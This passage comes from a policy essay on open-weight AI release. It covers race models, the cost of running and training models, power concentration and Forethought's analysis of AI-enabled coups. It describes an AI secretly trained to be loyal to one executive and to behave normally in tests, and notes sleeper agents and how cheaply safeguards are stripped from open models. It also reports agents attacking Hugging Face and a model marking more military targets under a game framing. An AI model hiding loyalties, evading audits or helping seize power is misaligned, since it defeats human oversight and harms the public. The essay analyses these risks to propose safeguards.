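- **The time defenders need.** For hacking, this means the time from finding a flaw to the day most users have installed the repair. For biology, it means the time to develop, make and distribute a treatment or vaccine.
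- **The time a delay would buy.** If an equally capable open model is likely to appear in two months, holding this one back gains two months at most.
- **The defenders it would reach.** Testers should count the organisations that would use the open model and could not get a closed one that does the same work.

A trial with 600 people would take months, and a rival might publish something better before it ended. Developers could reasonably reserve such trials for biology, where a mistake could kill the most people and defenders respond most slowly, and use quicker tests for hacking.

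Someone also has to set an absolute limit before the results come in. The case for publishing a new model is good if it is only slightly better at hacking than the best open one, most software makers can repair their flaws within a month, and thousands of small companies would use it to check their systems. But a model that roughly doubled a trained biologist's chance of making a dangerous virus should stay closed, even if the last open model had already come close to doing so, because nobody could distribute a vaccine in time.

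## Does sharing make a race to advanced AI more dangerous?

Openness could do harm even if no criminal downloaded a model. If sharing narrows the gap between rival developers, each has more reason to hurry and may skip safety work.

### Bostrom's argument about close races

Bostrom expected open development to leave developers closer together in the last stage of a race to superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier.

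A narrow lead leaves little time for safety work. Developers may be unable to design some controls until the rest of the system exists. If designing them then takes six months, as Bostrom supposes, a developer with a year's lead could do the work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would probably lose to someone less careful. A safe system may also perform worse, for example by running a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer that is far ahead can accept worse performance until it finds better controls.

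Bostrom thought more rivals would also make a race more dangerous, because a large enough group would contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and a larger group would find it harder to agree on restraint. He doubted that many AIs of similar strength would keep each other in check, partly because systems built from the same public code might share the same flaw.

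But sharing can also make the race safer, as he noted, if developers trust that they will benefit even if they lose.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned these ideas into a simple game. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so a less capable team can catch up by taking more risk. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

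A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is enmity, the loss a team feels when a rival wins safely. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. The leader chooses s. To win, the follower must choose a safety level below s − Δ.
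2. If the follower goes just below that level, its AI works with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. It therefore undercuts the leader only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. Sharing can change both Δ and e:

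| Case | Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Sharing cuts only the lead | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Sharing also cuts enmity to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Sharing also cuts enmity to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

Sharing makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Here the lead falls to a third of its old size, so enmity has to fall to less than a third of its own. It is hard to say whether real sharing does this, because nobody has measured enmity and the lead is on the same scale as safety, so the gap of several months between open and closed models can't simply be put into the formula.

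Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to lower enmity, along with building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Developers can also share profits while keeping the technology to themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise to share very large profits from AI. If such a promise cut enmity from 1 to 0.5 and left the lead at 0.3, the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%. Bostrom similarly suggests that developers hold shares in each other's companies. In this model, sharing profits is more likely to reduce the danger than publishing code, because it lowers enmity without helping the follower catch up.

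Enmity also depends on what teams believe. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racers may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. If so, teams are acting with more enmity than the facts justify, and correcting the mistake would make them more careful even if no one published a model.

### What rivals know about each other

Developers can reveal how capable their systems are without revealing how to build them. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that this kind of openness can be dangerous too. For two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

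| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks when the second team is close. At the lower level of enmity, teams that know their own capabilities are safer if they also know their rivals', so secrecy isn't always the better policy.

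Adding teams usually increases the danger. When teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. This strengthens Bostrom's worry, because open code makes it easier to enter the race.

In this model, each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any time. The firms run no risk while the more capable firm stays below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. Above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

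Firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and firms that are level at the threshold limit their speed to the pace of safety progress. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. Two close rivals can therefore restrain each other, a possibility that is missing from Bostrom's argument. Each knows that the other can start racing again, and neither wants the disaster that might follow.

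Knowledge of a rival's progress has the opposite effect here. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. Longer delays make it harder for the firms to keep pacing themselves.

The second model seems closer to the present AI industry, where companies can see each other's releases and revise their plans repeatedly. It supports openness about unreleased capabilities, which doesn't require publishing weights. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress favours restraint, which is a reason to share safety techniques even if everything else stays private.

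### If every finding is public at once

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about sharing. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three laboratories that each decide how much computing to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, but each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A year's lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize from 33% to 55%.

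In Gan's main example, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all moved at the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

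Gan then supposes that every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately. In that case, the laboratories slow down to the joint pace without a rule requiring it, because none can get ahead and win the prize by hurrying. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others, so each has to count the full danger that its research adds.

Armstrong and colleagues' model produces the opposite result for perfectly equal teams. If no team has a lead and there is any enmity between them, they undercut each other on safety until it reaches zero and disaster is certain. The results differ because these teams, even if they start out equal, keep any advantage they gain by cutting safety. Gan's laboratories must give away every advantage immediately, and they can't cut safety because the model fixes how much computing they spend on it.

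Actual releases are closer to the first case. Gan says they fall short of the ideal because they come with a delay, laboratories keep some research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals. A company that publishes a model's weights after months of private work, and is already training the next model in secret, still has plenty to gain from speed. Publishing a finished model therefore provides little of the benefit Gan describes, though it can help rivals catch up.

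### How developers respond to close rivals

There is little direct evidence on whether companies cut back on safety when a rival is close. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

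In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested people in a simplified race. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. Each unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

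The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Players were about as reckless with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, as the paper's title suggests, but this evidence is weaker. The effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company could harm everyone.

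Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits Bostrom's argument only partly. In April the company held back Mythos Preview, which is the kind of caution a lead is supposed to allow, but two months later it released the similarly powerful Fable 5 to the public. Outsiders can't tell whether pressure from rivals influenced that release.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon said they supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back international work on the tools needed for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition. The executives' statements show that they recognise the problem, but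 supporting a slowdown that hasn't begun requires little of them.

These events also bear on three simplifications in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

**One winner.** So far, coming second has not put a leading developer out of the race. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored Google's Gemini 3 Pro in April 2026, and in June Anthropic's Fable 5 topped another ranking. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also models a race that the weaker player can win by luck, so a small advantage does not guarantee victory. Both points weaken the case for cutting safety to gain a narrow lead. They may no longer apply if one system can improve itself much faster than its rivals can, the situation Bostrom had in mind.

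**One disaster.** In the model, only the winner's AI can do harm, and it does so once. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, before the race was over. Smaller accidents like this could frighten developers into being more careful. On the other hand, if any developer can cause a catastrophe, as Gan assumes, the losers are dangerous too.

**No regulator.** A safety rule that bound everyone would greatly reduce the chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, that chance is 90%. If a regulator forced both teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.6, the leader could go up to almost 0.7 and still win, so the chance would fall to about 30%. If the rule bound only the leader and it stayed at 0.6, the chance would fall to about 50%, but the follower could win the race with a safety level just under 0.5. Gan also finds that restraint by one laboratory lowers the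 risk from 75% to 57%, much less than a common rule would.

Existing American measures are much weaker than such a rule. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan expects the audits to lower the risk somewhat if they increase safety work, but not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster. The American government showed in June that it can force a company to withdraw a model, but that order applied only to Anthropic. Chinese developers have signed no comparable accord and can use whatever American companies publish.

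## Does open release spread power?

Supporters of open release accept some added misuse, and perhaps a closer race, because they expect openness to stop a few people from controlling advanced AI. Control could mean the power to use a model, change it, build the next one, or set the terms on which others do these things. Downloading a model gives people some of these powers much more fully than others.

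| Power | What a download gives | What other people still own |
|---|---|---|
| To use the model | A working copy that nobody can recall | Chips, electricity and data centres |
| To change it | The ability to retrain it or strip out its safeguards | More chips, and good training examples |
| To build the next one | A starting point, and a teacher for distillation | Thousands of chips, the original data and code, and experienced staff |
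| To set terms for others | Very little | The main download site, the chip supply, and the licence for the next version |

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, would take up about 1.5 terabytes even in compact form. To answer quickly, a computer must keep them all in the memory of its AI chips. One Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. Nineteen would hold the weights with almost no room for anything else, so a user would probably want 24, in three standard eight-chip servers.

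For their treaty, Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 chips at $500,000, so 24 would cost $750,000. Renting 24 at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $72 an hour, or about $630,000 a year. Newer chips have more memory, so a user would need fewer of them. The MIRI treaty would require anyone who owned the 24 chips to keep them in a monitored facility, even if they only used them to run a model that is free to download.

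The cost of changing the model depends on the method. Adjusting every parameter usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer also stores a record of how each one has been changing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so this would take 45 terabytes, or 560 H100s, at about $40,000 a day. Most people therefore leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which takes little more hardware than running the model.

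Two committees of the US Congress, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China (2026), warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest open model by Zhipu (also called Z.ai) for a few thousand dollars of computing. That is alarming for security, but it also shows how cheaply users can override a developer's choices. Users often do so, and Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted over 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen, though many are probably minor variations.

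Building a new model is much harder. Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took almost 10²⁵ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the 24 chips that run Kimi K3 would need about 33 years to do this. Finishing in three months would take around 3,200 chips and $21 million in rent, not counting failed experiments, data and salaries.

Even the companies that publish the leading open models feel short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

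### A university, a firm and a small state

Suppose a university, a mid-sized firm and a small state each download Kimi K3.

A university research group wants to study how the model stores facts. It rents 24 chips for two weeks, which costs about $24,000, and a research grant could cover that. The group can read and alter the numbers inside the model, publish what it finds, and let others repeat the work on an identical copy. An ordinary customer of a closed model cannot buy this access. The group still depends on a cloud company for the chips, has no realistic way to train a competing model, and would need the unpublished training data to find out why the model learned what it did.

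The firm wants to draft replies to customers. Sinolytics, a consultancy on China, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at $25 per million output tokens. At that price, the firm would have to produce 2.1 billion output tokens a month before renting its own chips cost less than using Opus, not counting Anthropic's charge for reading the customers' messages. That is roughly five million 300-word replies a month, and few mid-sized firms write nearly that many.

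The firm would probably do better to pay a hosting company that runs one copy for many customers, or to use a smaller model. At Sinolytics' price of $0.28 per million tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the same 2.1 billion tokens would cost under $600. TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* reports that Lindy, a San Francisco startup, moved some work from Anthropic to DeepSeek through an American host and cited savings of millions of dollars. Such a firm still depends on its host, but if several companies host the same weights, it can change hosts without changing models.

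A small state might want an assistant for public offices that works in its own language. To serve many offices and keep running if one site fails, it might buy ten sets of chips for $7.5 million and pay for buildings and staff on top of that. It could then keep tax and health records in the country. It would also have some protection against orders like the one that made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026, because they can't switch off a model on the state's own machines.

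The state could probably afford the $21 million run, and Switzerland's Apertus shows that public institutions can train a model. But to keep up with the frontier, the state would have to train a better one every few months. It also depends on foreign chips, and the countries that control them can change the rules. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely through data centres abroad, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The US could one day impose the same restriction on another country.

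### Whether openness helps the largest companies

All three still need things that large companies sell. This dependence is the basis of the best-known argument against expecting openness to spread power, made in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024). David Gray Widder studies the politics of technology, Meredith Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal, and Sarah Myers West co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

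"Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters" examines what AI requires: models, data, labour, programming tools and computing power. It accepts that open models let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend other people's work. But a company that publishes a model doesn't hand over its data centres, paid data workers or customers, so the paper concludes that openness alone doesn't change the concentration of power.

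They also argue that openness can make concentration worse. When a company gives away tools that become the standard, outsiders improve them for free, and their inventions fit easily into the company's products. Meta created PyTorch, the software that most researchers use to build models, and can hire people who already know it. Companies can also use the good reputation of open-source software to argue against regulation. Android, which Brookings cites as an encouraging precedent for open AI, also shows the problem. Google gives away the operating system, but phone makers that want its app store have to accept Google's terms.

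One reply is that a small firm usually has to choose between an open model and a closed one, and the closed one gives it even less power. The chairmen of two House committees, who are otherwise hostile to Chinese models, accept part of this argument. In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they listed "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" among the reasons to use Chinese models. The signatories of the July industry letter made a similar point about competition.

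Another reply is that the leading publishers of open models have changed. In 2024 the most prominent was Meta, which was already one of the world's richest companies. The leading publishers are now Chinese developers, which have far fewer chips than their American rivals and take business from the incumbents. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists the wish to undermine the American laboratories' revenue as one of five explanations for the releases.

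Both replies are good answers about using and changing models. They are weaker answers to Widder, Whittaker and West about building the next model, because an established company can lose sales and still own most of the chips.

### Usage and prices

The most cited figures on usage come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens found that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of worldwide use in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% the next year, with an average of about 13%, according to *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (ARY News).

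These shares may be a poor guide to the whole market, for several reasons:

- **Direct customers are missing.** A bank that buys straight from OpenAI doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data, so the figures probably overstate the share of open models.
- **Private copies are missing too.** A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't appear either. The House committees think spending data from such services could "drastically understate" Chinese use.
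- **Some of the use was free.** Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in weekly volume to free offers from Tencent and Nvidia.
- **Tokens differ in value.** Dataconomy reports that agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, produce more than half of the output tokens on OpenRouter. One agent stuck on a programming error can use more tokens than a lawyer who needs a single good answer.

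According to leonliao's Substack summary of an MIT working paper, open models caught up with closed ones on benchmarks within months, but closed models still handled about 80% of tokens at roughly six times the price. Habit, trust and the trouble of switching apparently protect the incumbents for a while, which slows the spread of power.

Estimates of the price gap vary widely because they compare different models. TechNode (2026) reports that the bank UBS puts Chinese prices at 10 to 20% of foreign ones, a gap of 5 to 10 times. The House committees found gaps of up to 30 times, and Sinolytics' prices for V4 Flash and Opus 4.8 are about 89 times apart. But V4 Flash is a small, fast model and Opus is much stronger, so much of the 89-fold gap reflects quality. UBS's range is probably the best guide to what a company would save by switching to a comparable model.

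It is less clear who pays for this. The House committees write that the leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and survive with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. UBS estimates their gross margins at 20 to 40% of revenue. Both can be true, because gross margin excludes the cost of research and training. Customers may be covering the cost of running current models while investors and the Chinese state pay to develop new ones.

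### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The House committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models and published their report on 20 November 2026. They found that the models are already widely used, though their use is hard to track, and that companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. They also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, that Beijing uses open release to make other countries dependent, and that the security risks are growing. The committees chose three companies as case studies, which can show how companies use the models but not how many use them.

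Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a contract with one. Both can use and change the models, and neither Alibaba nor anyone else in China can see their customers' data or raise their bill.

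Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, went further and built a commercial product, training its main coding model, Composer 2, on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), customers learned that the base model was Chinese only after an independent developer identified it.

Anysphere's dealings with its suppliers are a good test of the claim that openness spreads power. After SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion, OpenAI said it would stop offering its models on Cursor from November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Moonshot could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.5 in the same way. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, but it can choose when to do so.

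The outcome is less encouraging for anyone who hoped open models would produce independent rivals. An open model helped the startup Anysphere become valuable, but a company with vast resources that trains its own closed models then bought it.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which has more than half the market for the chips that run AI, confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's site hosts over three million models, and 18 million developers use it. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, so it has good reason to keep the site busy and open.

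Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will accept models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. Critics quoted by The Indian Express point out that Nvidia could keep that promise and still make the site's models run fastest on its own hardware. It could also decide which models visitors see first. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia take control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet judge how it will behave as owner.

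The purchase matters more because Nvidia already sells most of the chips and owns CUDA, the software for programming them. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, describes a French regulator's worry that the industry depends on CUDA, which many programs need to run on Nvidia's chips. She also notes that Nvidia has admitted choosing which customers to supply based on how soon it expects them to use the chips. With Hugging Face, Nvidia would also run the site where developers look for models.

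Still, a download site is easier to replace than a chip factory. Anyone may copy a permissively licensed model to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. If Nvidia treated competitors badly, the files would still be available elsewhere, though many developers might never look there.

### Whether Chinese models disperse power or move it

The House committees compare Chinese models to the network equipment that American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE, which was also cheap and good enough. Congress later had to pay $5 billion to replace it. The committees think models could be worse, because people can rename them and hide them in other products. Composer 2 shows that this worry is reasonable.

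But DoorDash's answers to the committees weaken the comparison. The company said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that the hardest case, a model embedded in a larger system, might take six months. Replacing them would be inconvenient, but far easier than removing equipment from thousands of towers. The committees' security case is also weak in places. They warn of risks that ordinary tests may miss, but Uren replies that this is true of any AI system, wherever its developer is based.

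The better argument that open models create dependence is that China could restrict future versions. The committees report that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives the weights away to sell the products around them, and so controls the resulting dependency. A ministry that builds on Qwen may find it convenient to rent Alibaba's servers as well, and after a few years it could rely on China for much more than the free model.

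Chinese developers also decide what the models learn. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This may be an accident of training rather than sabotage, but it affects users who never agreed to it, and they can retrain a model to remove the behavior only if they know about it.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing open models, everyone would keep the ones they already had. By Raschka's count for 3 December 2026, the best American open model trailed the best Chinese one by 84 days, so users who needed a newer model would be set back by about that long. That delay could then grow, because American developers would face less pressure to publish good open models.

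Chinese releases therefore give almost anyone who can pay for chips or a host the power to use and change models. They also move part of the power to build the next model, and to set its terms, from a few American companies to a few Chinese ones and the government they answer to. A small state is still better off than it would be with American suppliers alone, as long as the two countries compete for its business. If both governments decided to keep their best models within their borders, the small state would have Kimi K3, 240 ageing chips, and whatever its own researchers could make with them.

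## How a small group could abuse exclusive control

Many supporters of open models worry that the owners of the best AI will overcharge customers or cut them off. Worse, an owner could use that AI to overthrow a government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and can control robots able to replace soldiers.

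Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries, and workers to keep the economy going. Someone who wants to seize power must win over or frighten enough of these people, and any of them may refuse or warn others. AI that could do all their jobs would remove this obstacle. Strikes would no longer hurt the new ruler, and AI could even replace the allies who had helped with the coup. Making AI more obedient doesn't solve the problem, because an obedient system would help a plotter too.

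### How plotters could do without helpers

Leaders could openly make an institution's AI obey them above everyone else. Forethought expects public pressure for AI that also follows the law. But presidents and chief executives have authority to give orders, and it is hard to specify in advance when an AI should refuse.

Suppose a president facing a foreign threat rushes robots into the army. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, without deciding which takes priority. When the legislature tries to remove the president, he orders the robots to shut it down, and some obey where human soldiers would have refused. Those robots may be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

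AI could also have a hidden loyalty, like a spy who seems to work for one country and reports to another. The head of a leading AI company is best placed to arrange this:

1. The chief executive replaces most of the company's researchers with AI that follows his instructions.
2. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and to make sure it behaves normally in tests.
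3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually to the systems that control military robots.
4. The army tests the robots, finds nothing wrong and deploys them. The chief executive can then order them to seize power.

Auditors might miss the hidden loyalty because the company has much better AI than they do or won't let them see the model's weights and training data. Tests of the finished robots may also come too late, since the systems that built them could already have been working to pass those tests.

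The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to decisive abilities. Rising costs or a government-led merger could reduce the number of leading developers. Inside each developer, staff who now use the best models could lose access once AI does their jobs.

Senior officers could exploit exclusive control to stage a coup without any robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools break into it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters occupy the main government buildings while the other officers, thinking resistance is pointless, stay where they are.

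### Safeguards short of open release

Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups and to write limits into their government contracts. It also wants armies to buy AI from several developers and make sure no single person commands enough robots to take over. It wants each autonomous weapon to have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

Independent auditors should examine a model's weights, its training data and the code used to train it for hidden loyalties. Developers should also record a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, so that anyone can later check whether someone has changed them. These precautions have to work against the company's own executives, who are the most likely culprits.

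Developers should also share their most powerful abilities with several independent parties. How widely depends on the ability:

| Ability | Who should have it | What the sharing achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | A restricted group that several government bodies oversee | No single official or company can build weapons unobserved |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others | Defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the tools |
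| AI research | Staff from several teams, and auditors | Others can detect a hidden loyalty |
| Strategy and office work | The public, where possible | A plotter's opponents get equally good advice |

Forethought says that publishing everything would do most to prevent exclusive access. It does not recommend this, because terrorists and hostile states could also use some of the abilities. Open release would also undermine the other safeguards, because users can remove a downloaded model's refusals without being observed. Anthropic's gated access to Mythos is closer to what Forethought wants, though Anthropic itself chooses most of the users.

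A powerful leader could try to remove these safeguards before seizing power. Forethought responds that many would-be plotters are opportunists who might never try without an easy opportunity. It adds that some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent. For example, a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has made this example less reassuring.

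### Which steps remain unproven

All three dangers depend on AI far beyond what existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025. Since then, AI has improved most clearly at hacking, as Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra show. But finding flaws in ordinary software is much easier than taking over many military systems at once and keeping control of them.

Nobody has publicly shown robots that can fully replace soldiers, or a hidden loyalty that survives several generations of models and gets past serious auditors. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought described such deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. The chief executive's route therefore relies on the most unproven steps and the general's on the fewest, though the general's fails if enough officers distrust the adviser and call each other.

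The safeguards are also unproven. Since 8 October 2026, Anthropic's rules have barred customers from using Claude to build targeting software. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a November test in which the evaluation firm Vals AI showed models computer-generated battlefield images and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 36%, but in 82% when the researchers said it was a video game.

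Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards. The results show how far a model's behaviour can depart from its developer's written rules, even when the user openly states the purpose of the request. A more careful plotter could split the work into tasks that look like ordinary lobbying or security testing.

### What past coups suggest

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but says that even attempts are rare in mature democracies. It thinks this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

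The failed French coup of April 1961 fits this explanation. A group of retired generals seized Algiers to keep Algeria French. President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio and television, many conscripts refused to follow the rebels, and the revolt collapsed within days. Robots that obeyed only the generals would not have responded to his appeal. But human armies can also overthrow established democracies. Chile had had decades of elected governments when its armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende in 1973.

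This history supports the argument's basic premise, that plotters need cooperation. It can't show how likely AI is to replace that cooperation, and the low number of coups in democracies offers little reassurance if plotters no longer need it.

Coups have become less common in recent decades, and Forethought notes increasing concern about leaders who weaken the checks on their power from within. AI could help such leaders long before it could run a robot army. Governments often lack the staff to make full use of their legal powers. With cheap AI, a government could watch far more people and enforce minor laws against its opponents while ignoring the same offences by its friends. Each step might be legal, and no soldier would have to disobey the constitution.

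### Would wider access deter a coup or arm more plotters?

There is no known attempt at an AI-enabled coup, so there is no direct evidence on whether wide access to AI would protect people from one. The answer probably depends on which AI ability is shared. Wide access to good political advice would mostly protect people, because such advice is about as useful to a president's opponents as to the president, and a citizen who asked an AI how to seize power would still need an army.

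Sharing a model that can hack is more dangerous. A colonel with 500 loyal soldiers might need only a way to disrupt the rest of the army's communications to attempt a coup, and a downloaded model could provide it. Publishing the model would give the president's opponents better defences, but it would also increase the number of people who could attempt a coup, because there are far more colonels than presidents.

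Open release doesn't make everyone equally powerful either. At 24 chips per copy, a small state with 240 chips could run ten copies of Kimi K3, while a company with 240,000 could run 10,000. Forethought warns that sharing a model may not be enough if only a few people have the computing power to get the most out of it.

For hacking and weapons research, giving access to several rival institutions seems safer than either exclusive control or publication. It works only if those institutions are really independent. If one president appoints the heads of all the agencies with access, that president keeps most of the control.

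### The gap between internal and public models

Exclusive access is more dangerous if a laboratory's best internal models are much stronger than those the public can use. Outsiders know little about this gap. Forethought wrote in 2025 that companies already used models internally for months before releasing them, and that no rule required them to tell the public what those models could do. Later that year California passed a law requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public has no right to see the summaries.

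The known delays before public release are mostly a few months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview two months before it released Fable 5 to the public, and it must have had Mythos Preview for some time before that, so two months is a minimum. The companies chose to reveal these cases, and a model they never announced could be further ahead.

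Insiders can also do more with the same model. Forethought says employees get versions with few safeguards, while the public later gets more restricted ones. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5, the model completed most of the simulated cyber operations once the ordinary safeguards no longer applied. An executive who can switch the safeguards off therefore has abilities that ordinary customers lack, even on the day of release.

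A delay of a few months would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. If progress became four times as fast, a three-month delay would leave the public as far behind as a year's delay does now.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

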